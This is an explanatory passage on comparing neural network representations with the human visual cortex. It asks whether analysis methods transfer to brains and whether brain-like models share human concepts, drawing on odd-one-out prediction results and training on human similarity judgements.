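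The method must also work on brains. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that traditional methods that keep only the most prominent dimensions have missed most of the information about images in visual cortex. These methods would probably also miss weak features in a network, however similar it was to a brain.

Networks are still useful for testing these methods, because researchers can repeat an experiment exactly and undo an ablation. McCoy and colleagues took their formula from cognitive science and checked it by replacing the networks' own codes. They did not first have to show that the networks were brain-like. A successful check shows that the method works on that network, but using it on a brain requires separate evidence that the brain meets the same assumptions.

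### Does a brain-like network share human concepts?

People and networks can group pictures in the same way for different reasons. To share a concept, they would also have to agree about unfamiliar cases and use the concept in similar ways. High scores on ordinary photographs can't establish this, since even high-scoring networks had metamers that people couldn't recognise.

There is some evidence that models and people group objects in similar ways. Mahner and colleagues used data from people who chose the odd one out of three objects. The more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted 42% of these choices and the more specific half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. Across models, greater universality correlated at 0.76 with better predictions of people's choices. The more universal dimensions therefore contain more of what matters to people, but they still predicted fewer than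 half of the choices.

Researchers can also make models more human-like by training them further on human similarity judgements. In eight of nine models, this increased universality, and it also improved predictions of behaviour and of activity in monkey cortex. This suggests that human judgements and the features networks share have something in common. It doesn't show that models would have acquired human concepts on their own, because the extra training supplied the human judgements.

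*The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that what a dimension represents is a further question. A dimension that is high for every dog in a set of photographs could represent dogs, fur, or pets. To tell these apart, a researcher could show the network a hairless dog, a wolf and a dog-shaped cushion, then change the activity along that dimension and see which of the network's answers change.
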